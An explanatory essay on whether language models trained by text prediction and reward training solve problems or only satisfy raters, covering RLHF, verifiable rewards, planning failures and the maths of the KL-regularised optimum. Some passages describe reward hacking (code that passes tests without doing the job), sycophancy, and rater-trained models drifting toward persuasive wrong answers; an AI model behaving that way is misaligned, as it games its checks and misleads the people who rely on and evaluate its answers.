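# Can language models trained by prediction and reward solve problems, or do they only produce what raters accept?

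## How language models are trained, and what the dispute is about

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text, one word or word fragment (a "token") at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers first train the models to predict existing text, which has usually taken most of the computing power, and then use rewards to make some outputs more likely and others less. People who agree on every detail of this training still disagree about what it produces. Some think the finished model gives whatever the people or programs that scored it would accept. Others think it has learned to solve problems and that the scoring made it better at solving them.

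The question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" can illustrate how the training stages differ. The answer is 77 (2 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 11 + 13 + 17 + 19). Lambert (2026), a researcher who has trained several openly released models, uses this question in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to explain the newest training method, but it also works for the older ones.

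### The training stages

In next-token prediction, engineers collect an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and adjust the model until it assigns high probability to each token given the tokens before it. The quantity they minimise is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, D for the collection of text, and P for the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The primes below 20 add up to 77". At the last token, the loss falls as the model gives more probability to "77", by the same amount whether the model adds the primes or remembers a similar page. If the page mistakenly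 has "78" instead, training pushes the model towards "78".

The result is a base model. Given the prime question, it may well continue with a second question, about primes less than 30, because exercise sheets list one question after another. In an example from Lambert, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced "George W. Bush", then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an act on internet gambling and some facts about the calendar. The base model had learned the fact but had not learned to stop after answering.

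Instruction tuning trains the model to answer questions. The loss is the same as before, but the text now consists of questions paired with good answers, and usually only the answer's tokens count towards the loss. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 such examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe much of the field copied. Tülu 3, an open recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, used about a million, most of them written by other language models. After this stage the model will probably reply to the prime question with a sentence and a number. It is still imitating, though, and has had no feedback on its own attempts.

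Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) introduces feedback on the model's responses. From here on, we can think of the model as a policy, a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. Developers sample two responses and ask a rater, a person paid to judge outputs, which is better. Suppose one response to the prime question is friendly and neatly laid out but counts 1 as a prime and arrives at 78, while the other is just "77". A careful rater picks 77, but one who is hurried or unsure whether 1 is prime may pick the friendlier response.

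Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each response y to a prompt x a single score r, and the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability that raters prefer the first response:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

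If the friendly wrong answer scores 2 and the bare right one scores 1, the reward model predicts that raters will choose the wrong one 73% of the time. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which raises the score of the answer raters chose relative to the one they rejected. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so no particular score means "correct". Lambert points out that the chosen response in the data is also often just better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

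Finally the policy trains against the reward model. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the parameters so as to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where π is the policy and π_ref the model at the start of this stage. The second term is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the output distribution away from where it began, and β sets its size. This objective has an exact optimum, which is the starting distribution reweighted by reward, and that fact carries a good deal of weight in the dispute.

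Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the loop but replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that marks an output right or wrong. For the prime question, the model writes out intermediate reasoning, its chain of thought, and puts a final number in a box. A short script extracts the number and returns 1 if it equals 77 and 0 otherwise. For programming tasks, the verifier is usually a set of tests that run the model's code on known cases. Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts at the prime question and three end in 77. Training makes the tokens in those three attempts more likely and the tokens in the other thirteen less likely. In the common variants that compare attempts with one another, the model learns almost nothing if all sixteen attempts fail or all sixteen succeed. The script checks only the boxed number, so a chain of thought with two errors that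 cancel out still receives a reward of 1.

Commercial developers combine these stages. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that popularised RLVR in early 2025, was first trained on more than 100,000 curated samples of reasoning, then went through a long run of reinforcement learning with verifiers. Next, DeepSeek sampled outputs from this model, kept the good ones and trained the model to predict about 800,000 examples, most of them from these outputs, a step known as rejection fine-tuning. A last round of reinforcement learning used verifiers for reasoning problems and reward models for everything else. By Lambert's figures, the reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million DeepSeek had used for training on text prediction. That share has since grown across the industry, and several developers in 2026 train a set of specialist models by reinforcement learning and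 then merge their skills into one model. Raters, verifiers and other models therefore all shape a current model's behaviour, so anyone making a claim about what reward training does has to specify which reward.

### The filter view

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had left OpenAI earlier that year, summed up the sceptical case by writing that the reward model "is just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison, 2024). It gives high scores to the responses that raters statistically seem to like, which is not the same as solving the problem.

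In the full post, *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024), Karpathy argues for this with a thought experiment about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go. AlphaGo learned from winning and losing. Suppose its developers had instead shown people pairs of board positions, collected 100,000 judgements about which looked better, and trained a reward model on them. Karpathy expected that good-looking positions might not win games and, worse, that the optimiser would soon find odd positions, unlike anything in the reward model's training data, that got high scores by accident. He reported the equivalent problem in language models, which after enough training against a reward model may answer many prompts with something like "The the the the the" because it happens to score highly. Developers therefore stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps, whereas AlphaGo could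 keep training.

Karpathy thought RLHF had some use, because most people find it easier to pick the best of several poems about paperclips than to write a good one. A model that learns from their choices can therefore end up writing better than they do. On this account, the model is limited by what raters can recognise as good, which is some way above what they can produce.

Human judgement still limits what a model can learn from rewards, and this limit is central to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). David Silver led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They object to rewards that rest on "human prejudgement", where an expert approves a proposed action before anyone has seen its results. A model trained on such rewards, they write, "cannot discover better strategies that are underappreciated by the human rater".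 They see the same defect in imitating human text. A system trained on the reasoning of a thousand years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and one trained on the reasoning of three hundred years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these by running experiments, which imitation leaves out. Silver was still defending the position in a WIRED interview in April 2026, according to rustj in *The Shape of the Ask*.

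None of this applies to the verifier, which checks whether the answer is 77, not whether a rater likes it. The filter view therefore needs a different argument to cover RLVR. Reinforcement can only act on responses that the model has sampled. If none of the sixteen attempts succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce; if three do, the model could evidently already solve the problem some of the time. On this account, RLVR is a form of sharpening, which makes the base model's existing correct outputs more frequent without adding new ones. The verifier applies a stricter standard than the rater, but it still selects among outputs that the model learned to produce by copying people.

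Researchers who are not arguing the sceptical case describe training in similar terms. LIMA, a 2023 paper on instruction tuning, proposed that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely during next-token prediction and that later training mostly selects a style of response. Lambert calls his weaker version of this idea the elicitation theory. He compares the base model to the chassis of a racing car, from which a good team extracts more speed over the season. His example is OLMoE, a small open model whose developers raised its average score on a set of benchmarks from 35 to 48 by redoing the later stages of training while leaving most of the original text-prediction training unchanged. That gain is consistent both with the base model having abilities it had not shown and with the later training having taught it something new.

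### The view that training builds problem solvers

The other side argues that much of what people write records the solving of problems, as in worked exercises, proofs, repairs to broken programs, and arguments that respond to other arguments. A model can memorise that the primes below 20 add up to 77, but it cannot memorise every sum that might appear in a text it has not seen. The surest way to a low loss on all of them would be to learn the procedure. The model also does not have to produce the answer in one step. Silver and Sutton themselves grant that a model which writes tokens into its own context and reads them back can in principle carry out any algorithm.

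Reward then improves this general competence, as winning improved AlphaGo's play. When Karpathy wrote his post, nobody had, in his view, convincingly run real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. According to Willison (2025), the turn to verifiable rewards began with OpenAI's release of o1 the following month, and nearly every other major laboratory followed. Language models have since received the kind of reward that Karpathy found missing, in mathematics and code. The tasks he listed as lacking an objective reward were summarising an article, answering a slightly ambiguous question about a software installation, telling a joke, and rewriting Java code in Python. A test suite can now score most of what matters in the Java task, but jokes are still as hard to score as they were then.

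By December 2025, Karpathy was describing RLVR as a major new stage of training. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that models trained this way learn without instruction to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth over them, in ways that "look like 'reasoning' to humans". No rater had to know beforehand which intermediate steps would suit the model. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning for LLM* reports his doubts about the method.

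Silver and Sutton supply the most striking example for this side, because they only ever objected to rewards based on human judgement. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had accumulated over many years. It then generated a hundred million more, with a proof checker accepting or rejecting each step, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof is a specialised prover, so its success does not automatically carry over to a chat model trained on boxed answers. But it shows that a system learning from a verifier can go far beyond the human examples it started with.

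Defenders of reward training reply that the outputs it selects from change as training proceeds, so it can do more than sharpen what the base model already does. Suppose a problem needs two tricks, and the base model uses each of them in one attempt out of a hundred. If the two are independent, both appear together in one attempt out of ten thousand, which is too rare for training to find. Now suppose the model first trains on easier problems that need only one trick each, until it uses each trick half the time. It will then solve the hard problem in one attempt out of four. Each round of training only selected among outputs the model already produced, but by the end the model can solve a problem it almost never solved before.

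Lambert also reports that base models trained with reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems score higher on a wide range of reasoning tests, including some subjects absent from the training. This is hard to explain if the models merely learned which answers their training verifier accepts. Sharpening explains it more easily, since a general habit such as checking one's work could have been rare in the base model and become common. Lambert himself concludes that the elicitation theory will probably hold only for light training recipes and fail for the heaviest ones. This is more a forecast than a finding, because his main reason is the growth in computing power used for training on rewards.

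### Three questions in one dispute

The two sides often argue about different things, because "it only produces what raters accept" combines claims that can be true or false independently.

Whether the reward tracks correctness or only acceptance depends on the task and on who or what does the scoring. For the prime question, the verifier's reward exactly tracks whether the final number is correct. For a summary or a piece of medical advice, a reward model tracks what raters like, and its known biases include favoring long answers and sycophancy, which means agreeing with what the user already believes. Verifiers can also miss errors. Tests of a program cover only the cases that someone thought to write down, and a model may find code that passes them without doing the job, which is one form of reward hacking.

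One dispute is whether reward training adds abilities to a model or selects among those it already has. The answer depends on what counts as having an ability. A language model gives every possible string of tokens some probability above zero, so strictly speaking, training never makes an impossible output possible. The question is meaningful only for a given number of attempts, so researchers compare models before and after training by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model's success rate rises from one in ten thousand to nine in ten, calling the change selection or a new ability is equally consistent with the result.

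Whether the finished model solves problems also depends on what the base model learned from prediction, which gets too little attention in the dispute over rewards. If the base model solves the prime question by finding the primes and adding them, then a reward that only makes this happen more often is selecting a real solution, and the finished model solves problems even if the filter view is right about the reward. If the base model only reproduces the look of worked arithmetic, selection can only pick out imitations that happen to reach the right answer. So a person can fully accept sharpening and still think that language models solve problems. Silver and Sutton take nearly the opposite position. They think that prediction gives competent imitation, and that the right kind of reward could take a system well beyond it.

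### Four tests of problem solving

Weighing the evidence requires a standard for what counts as solving a problem that does not assume an answer to the dispute. Four working tests are enough for this purpose.

A solution should be correct regardless of a rater's opinion. The answer 77 meets this test, as does a proof that a checker accepts or a program that runs. The test rules out the answer 78, however friendly the wording, but it doesn't distinguish a model that worked out 77 from one that memorised it.

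The model should also succeed on new problems. Summing the primes between 41,300 and 41,500 is a better test than summing the primes below 20, since the answer to the second must appear in many places on the web. Problems can resemble the training text to varying degrees, and outsiders can rarely inspect that text, so the most convincing cases are problems that nobody had solved when the model was given them.

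A model that can solve a problem should still solve it after changes that make no difference to the problem. If the model answers 77 when given the question alone, but gives a different answer when the question mentions that the person asking is called Maria and owns twenty pencils, it was responding at least partly to the wording. People sometimes fail this test too, so it is useful to compare how much the same changes affect the model and a competent person.

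Lastly, some process inside the model should work out the answer. A written chain of thought that lists the primes and adds them is weak evidence of this, because the model could have reached the answer by another route and written steps that played no part in it. Researchers can get stronger evidence by altering an intermediate step, or the internal activity that appears to represent it, and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

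A pocket calculator passes all four tests in arithmetic, yet few people would say it understands what a number is. Some philosophers would therefore require more before agreeing that a language model solves problems, for instance that it grasps what its symbols refer to, or has its own reason to care whether the answer is right. Experiments on trained models can measure how far a model passes the four tests, on which problems, and after which kind of training, but they provide little evidence about whether it meets those further requirements.

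## Arguments about whether predicting text can lead to problem solving

### The stochastic parrot argument

The best-known argument against language models is that they don't understand what their symbols refer to. Bender, Gebru and colleagues made this argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), as part of a longer warning about the harms of large models, such as the biases they learn from web text.

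Bender and colleagues start from the idea that a language pairs forms, the marks on the page, with the meanings people use them to convey. A language model trains only on the forms. People who talk to each other also have intentions and some idea of what the listener already knows, whereas a model's training never involves sharing a thought with anyone. Bender and colleagues conclude that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it, and no representation of the world or of the reader. They argue that the text seems coherent because readers automatically look for an intention behind fluent sentences. In their words, the model is "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how those forms tend to combine, much as a parrot repeats sounds.

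They also cite evidence from models such as Google's BERT, which had beaten earlier systems on tests meant to measure language understanding. Researchers who removed accidental cues from the questions found that the models had been relying on those cues.

The argument's weak step is inferring that a system trained only on form has no model of the world. How much a system can learn from form alone depends on the subject. Text can't teach anyone what a pineapple tastes like, but the rules for writing correct sums are rules about form. A system that has learned to apply them will add the primes below 20 and get 77, whether or not it knows what a number is. So even if Bender and colleagues are right about meaning, they could be wrong about problem solving. The evidence from altered tests is relevant to problem solving, but it concerns models from 2021 and earlier, and researchers have to repeat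 such tests on each new model.

### Yudkowsky's reply: predicting can be harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI for over twenty years, argues in his 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* against the view that a system trained on human text can never become more capable than the people who wrote it. (GPT is the name of OpenAI's family of models.) Many people draw that conclusion from the parrot picture. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet, and to consider whether this would take no more intelligence than the cleverest person who wrote any of it had.

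One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. If the page's author starts with 89 and 97, writing "8633, 89, 97" takes a single multiplication. Given "8633", the model has to assign probabilities to what comes next. If it can only narrow the next number to the 25 primes below 100, it can give 89 a probability of about 1/25, which adds 3.2 to the loss (counting each number as one token). To do better, it has to factor 8633. Dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on would find 89 on the 24th attempt. A model that could do this would give 89 a probability close to 1, adding almost nothing to the loss.

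Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can take more ability than producing it. A computer can quickly multiply two primes several hundred digits long and write the product followed by the primes. Predicting the primes from the product would require factoring it, and nobody knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a GPT to do it either.

Yudkowsky then argues that ordinary text contains many milder cases. The results section of a scientific paper records what happened in an experiment, which the author only had to write down but the model has to anticipate. The model also has to predict which mistakes a particular person will make, whereas the person makes them without trying. An author may spend days on a paragraph that the model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. In all these cases, a model that had already passed the writer's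 ability would still lower its loss by predicting better. He adds that because the model's task is so different from being a person, it would be surprising if the model ended up thinking as people do.

The example with small primes also shows why a low loss can mislead. Pairs of different primes below 100 have only 300 products, and a model could memorise all of them without learning to factor. It would then fail on a product of two larger primes.

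The main reply posted under the essay agrees that predicting text can require more than human ability, but argues that this tells us very little about what a particular model will learn. A perfect score would require factoring enormous numbers, but real models have limited parameters and computation, so training favours whatever reduces the loss most efficiently. Using much of a model's capacity to predict a few pages of prime factors, or a writer's random slips, would be inefficient. Systematic mistakes are worth predicting, but often the simplest way to predict them is to reproduce the process that caused them, which is something like imitation.

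The reply also questions whether one can rank people and models by the difficulty of their tasks. A phone can store a 50,000-digit number that no person could remember, and nobody concludes that the phone is more intelligent. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to refute the claim that a model trained to imitate human text cannot exceed human ability. His essay does refute that claim, but it does not show that training on text can bring a model near human ability, let alone past it.

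### Sutskever's imaginary wise person

In March 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, disputed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that next-token prediction could at best match human performance. Sutskever replied that one could ask a good enough model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even if no such person exists. He argued that to predict text well, the model must understand "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token", which for human text includes the thoughts, feelings and ideas that make people act as they do. It could then work out how someone with a new combination of traits would behave, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

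A model trained to predict text can be more accurate than the typical person who wrote that text. Suppose 60 out of 100 web pages correctly give the sum of the primes below 20 as 77, and the other 40 give various wrong answers. A model that has learned these frequencies and always gives the most likely answer will be right every time, although only 60% of the authors were. This fails if too many authors make the same mistake. If most of them counted 1 as a prime, for example, the model would answer 78.

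Sutskever's claim goes further than this, but the imaginary wise person has written nothing, so nothing in the training corrects the model's guess about what she would write. The model might extrapolate from whatever makes some people reason better than others, or it might imitate the lines ordinary authors give to wise characters. Both would predict the existing text equally well. Silver and Sutton's example of a system trained on the reasoning of three hundred years ago raises the same difficulty, because the system could imagine a wiser physicist but would have no experiments from which to learn where Newton was wrong.

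By November 2025, Sutskever himself had doubts about how far models extrapolate. In Patel's second interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, he argued, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that models make. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and then does worse in a career than a gifted student who practised for 100. Strictly speaking, these doubts are compatible with his earlier claim, because they are about whether training produces a model that predicts well enough, and the claim was about what follows if it does.

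### People and models at the same task

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested people on the task that the models train for. Sixty people read web text one token at a time, guessing each token before seeing the correct one. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, scored 56% on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, an open model with less than a thousandth as many parameters, beat every participant. Practice hardly helped, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

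Part of this gap may come from the way models cut text into tokens, which the players had not studied. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. A player's single best guess also doesn't show how likely they think the other tokens are, so the researchers ran a second game in which 54 people gave odds on which of two tokens came next. The researchers used these odds to estimate people's score on the loss used to train the models, and people again did worse than fairly small models, such as GPT-2 large. The estimate assumes all the players shared the same beliefs about the next token and played optimally, and the researchers call the second assumption questionable.

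Yudkowsky is right that predicting text is a different task from the things people usually do with text. The results are much weaker evidence for the claim that models reason than for this one. Shlegeris and colleagues start from the common view that the models of the time were worse than people at answering questions and writing code, tasks where one would expect reasoning to show. A model can also get much better at predicting text by learning how often rare names and stock phrases occur.

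*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) reports that as language models get better at predicting words, their probabilities at first fit data on human reading more closely, but beyond a certain point the fit gets worse. One explanation it considers is that models remember far more than people do, both of their training text and of the passage they are processing.

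### A planning problem that training on text can fail to teach

Critics have long argued that a system which writes one token at a time cannot plan. A common version, which Yann LeCun among others has put forward, is that errors compound. If each token has a probability ε of being wrong, and only one response of length L is correct, the chance of producing it is

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-\varepsilon)^{L}$$

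With an error rate of 1% and 200 tokens, only about 13% of responses are free of errors.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, regard this as a lesser problem. The formula assumes the model has already learned to predict each next token with 99% accuracy. Such a model has more or less learned the right plan and only makes mistakes while carrying it out, so a program that detects errors and goes back to try again could correct them. They worry more that training might never teach the model the plan.

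Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing, the usual way of training on text, can lead to what they call a Clever Hans cheat. When a model learns to predict the fifth token of an answer, it is given the four correct tokens before it, even if it would have written different ones. Those tokens can reveal so much that the model never learns to solve the problem. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

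They designed a path-finding task to show this. A small instance comes from Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, and has three arms leading out from the node 4:

- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6
- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3

The model gets the connections as a shuffled list of pairs, not grouped by arm. For example, it might get 2–7, 4–9, 10–6, 4–5, 1–3, 8–2, 9–1, 4–8, 5–10, followed by the start, 4, and the goal, 7. The correct answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. A person would probably work backward from the goal. Only 2 leads to 7, only 8 leads to 2, and 4 leads to 8, so the path must go through 8.

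During training, the model has to predict three nodes after the start:

| Correct answer so far | Next node | What is enough to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | Working out which arm ends at 7 |
| 4, 8 | 2 | Finding the pair that begins with 8 |
| 4, 8, 2 | 7 | Finding the pair that begins with 2 |

The first row needs a plan, while the last two need only a simple look-up, which models learn quickly. A model that has learned only the look-up gives 8, 5 and 9 a probability of one third each, so its remaining loss is 1.1, all from the first row. When it has to answer without help, it picks an arm at random, follows it correctly to the end, and reaches the right goal a third of the time.

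Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the remaining loss does little to push the model towards the real solution, because by then the task has become much harder to learn. To get the first node right, the model must chain several steps back from the goal, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong. With ten candidate operations for each step, five steps allow 100,000 combinations. Under the assumptions of their proof, the loss improves only when all five steps are right, so the model gets no signal from getting some of them right. It could have learned the intermediate steps from predicting nodes further along the path, but it already predicts those nodes by look-up.

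Their results fit this account. They trained a small transformer, GPT-2 large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on up to 200,000 graphs until the models fitted the training examples perfectly. On new graphs with the same shape but different numbers, accuracy was about 1/d, where d is the number of arms, the same as random guessing. To check for the cheat, they gave the trained models a random first step, and in nearly every setting the models almost always followed that arm, wherever it led. When they reversed the answers in the training text, so that the model had to write 7, 2, 8, 4, even the models trained from scratch learned the task. The architecture could therefore represent the solution, and training could find it, as long as the text gave the answer in a convenient order.

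### How far the failure extends

Frydenlund repeated the experiment with two million training examples and a small transformer, and it failed again. He then trained the model to predict only the first node. This removes the cheat, but the model still did no better than chance, which suggests that the cheat is harmful because it keeps the model from learning the task from the other nodes. The layout of the problem also mattered a great deal. When he kept the pairs of each arm together and in order, and put the start and goal before the graph, all eleven training runs succeeded for graphs with two, three, four and five arms. This is a limited success, because the ordered list already contains much of the structure that the model was supposed to recover. When he fully shuffled the pairs, putting the start and goal first made no difference.

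Researchers have also changed what the model has to predict. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the correct answer in the input with uninformative placeholders, so that the model had to work out the whole path from the graph. In most settings the model could not learn even the training examples, but it solved the task on some easier graphs, where it learned the nodes nearest the goal first. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) describes an objective that trains the model to predict tokens in many different orders. A model trained this way reached 100% accuracy on a version of the task, against about 50% for the two other methods compared.

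A more common remedy is multi-token prediction, in which the model learns to predict several future tokens at once. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) found that it consistently beat next-token prediction on path-finding, a puzzle called countdown, and boolean satisfiability, which asks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. The advantage held over a wide range of model and dataset sizes. However, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several objectives of this kind made models significantly worse at predicting the very next token in experiments on simple children's stories.

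Another approach keeps ordinary next-token prediction but changes the training text. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserted a later node from the path into the training answers as a subgoal. For the small graph above, the answer would identify 2 as a node on the path before listing the full path, 4, 8, 2, 7. Models trained with one version of this method solved graphs with longer paths, even when they had to generate the subgoals themselves.

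This fix shows how narrow the original failure is. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that their task leaves out the intermediate steps, and that other work had shown models can learn otherwise unlearnable problems if the training text spells out those steps first. If the text read "7 comes from 2, 2 comes from 8, 8 comes from 4, so the path is 4, 8, 2, 7", predicting each token would again take only a look-up or a copy, and these predictions together would solve the problem. Worked exercises and many proofs write out intermediate steps in this way.

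Writers often don't work out a text in the order it is read. A novelist may decide on a backstory before inventing the conflict that opens the book, and readers see only the finished order. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on such novels would learn to write resolutions that follow from what came before, but would choose its conflicts and backstories at random and then force an ending onto them. They had not tested this conjecture, but their result does refute the idea that next-token prediction, given enough examples, will always learn whatever procedure produced the text. It is much less clear how often this matters for models trained on a large part of the web, since those models see the same kinds of problem written out in many different ways.

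### Whether the objective describes the mechanism

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks that people who call a model "just a next-token predictor" confuse the process that shaped it with what it does. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), he compares models with people. Evolution selected human genomes for survival and reproduction, and companies design models to make money. Neither process could specify everything in advance, so both produced systems that learn. Alexander relies on predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections to predict better. He thinks next-token prediction plays roughly the same role for a model.

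A model trained to predict text may learn methods that are not themselves prediction. Similarly, evolution shaped the human brain, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction, and a monk can use the same brain to choose celibacy. Alexander suggests that children learn to add partly because addition predicts what a teacher will say after "three plus three is", but that they then add without trying to predict anybody. He sees no reason why a model's arithmetic should be different. He cites work by Anthropic on how Claude decides where to break a line of text, which found a geometric calculation inside the model instead of a table of likely next tokens.

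This is a good argument against inferring from the training objective alone that a model cannot reason. The argument holds even if predictive coding is false, because the comparison with evolution supports the same conclusion. But it leaves open whether any particular model reasons. Alexander allows that people and models will use different algorithms and that some of the differences may be important.

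The best reply starts from those differences, and it can draw on work that predates his essay. A training objective affects which mechanisms are easy to learn, even though it does not describe the mechanism itself. On the path-finding task, a model trained with teacher forcing learned to rely on a look-up and a guess, although the same architecture was capable of the real solution. According to the main reply to Yudkowsky, brains and models do both predict, but what matters is the data they predict from and the limits they work under. If Sutskever is right that people generalise far better from far less data, these differences have large effects. The fact that both predict would then be poor evidence that a model has learned to add in the way a child has.

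The reversed version of the path-finding task supports both Alexander and this reply. Two models can have the same architecture, graphs and next-token objective, yet the one that learns to write 4, 8, 2, 7 ends up guessing which arm to take, while the one that learns to write the path in reverse, as 7, 2, 8, 4, solves the problem.

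## What the mathematics of reward training allows

Reward training starts from a model that has learned to predict text. If training with the standard objective worked perfectly, one could calculate the trained model's probabilities from the starting model's probabilities and the rewards.

### The optimum of the objective

The policy that maximises the objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty, has a simple form. For a prompt x, multiply the starting probability π_ref of every output y by exp(r/β), where r is the output's reward and β sets the size of the penalty, then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1:

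$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z. If we put this in place of r in the objective, π_ref cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right] = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

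The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest exactly when π equals π\*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this short proof of the well-known result.

Under this formula, two outputs with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had before training. If one output scores 2 points more than another and β is 1, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A smaller β makes the factor larger.

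### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the formula has the form of Bayes' rule. To revise beliefs, the rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Here the prior is the starting model's distribution over texts, and exp(r/β) takes the place of the likelihood of the evidence. Suppose the reward for a text is the logarithm of the probability that it is inoffensive, and β is 1. Then exp(r) is that probability, and the optimum is the distribution of the starting model's texts given that they are inoffensive.

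This reading also explains why the penalty is needed. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, even if the reward perfectly captures what people want. A model asked for a poem would write the same poem every time. Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. They argue that maximising reward without the penalty makes models repetitive, and that some methods get comparable results by matching a target distribution without using reinforcement learning. They admit that their account doesn't explain some regularities, such as why reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF.

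Bayes' rule gives the filter view an exact form. Without any training, one can sample from the starting model and keep each output with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and the remaining outputs will follow π\*. A perfectly trained model therefore writes what the filtered starting model would have written, but without generating the rejected outputs.

### The same model trained on raters and on a verifier

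Suppose a model answers a hard mathematics question correctly 10% of the time, and half of its correct answers are clumsily written. Another 30% of its answers are wrong but persuasive, and 60% are plainly wrong. Raters like clear writing and cannot spot the persuasive errors. A verifier gives 2 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one. With β = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Kind of answer | Before training | Raters' reward | Old probability × exp(reward) | After training on raters | After training on the verifier |
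|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 5% | 2 | 0.369 | 12.9% | 22.5% |
| Correct but clumsy | 5% | 0 | 0.050 | 1.8% | 22.5% |
| Wrong but persuasive | 30% | 2 | 2.217 | 77.6% | 18.3% |
| Plainly wrong | 60% | −1 | 0.221 | 7.7% | 36.6% |

Training on the raters' scores raises the share of correct answers only from 10% to about 15%, while the share of persuasive errors rises from 30% to about 78%. The training works like a filter that starts with 1,000 answers and keeps all 350 that scored 2, about 7 of the 50 clumsy but correct ones, and about 30 of the 600 plainly wrong ones. Of the 387 left, 57 are correct. Because almost all of the plain errors are gone, the model looks far better to its raters than it is.

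The verifier raises correct answers to about 45%. It is indifferent to persuasion, so persuasive and plain errors shrink in the same proportion.

Reducing β lets the model move further from its starting point, which takes the verifier's model towards 100% correct. With the raters' model, the share of correct answers settles at one in seven, because clear correct answers and persuasive errors have the same reward and so keep their original ratio of one to six however far β is reduced.

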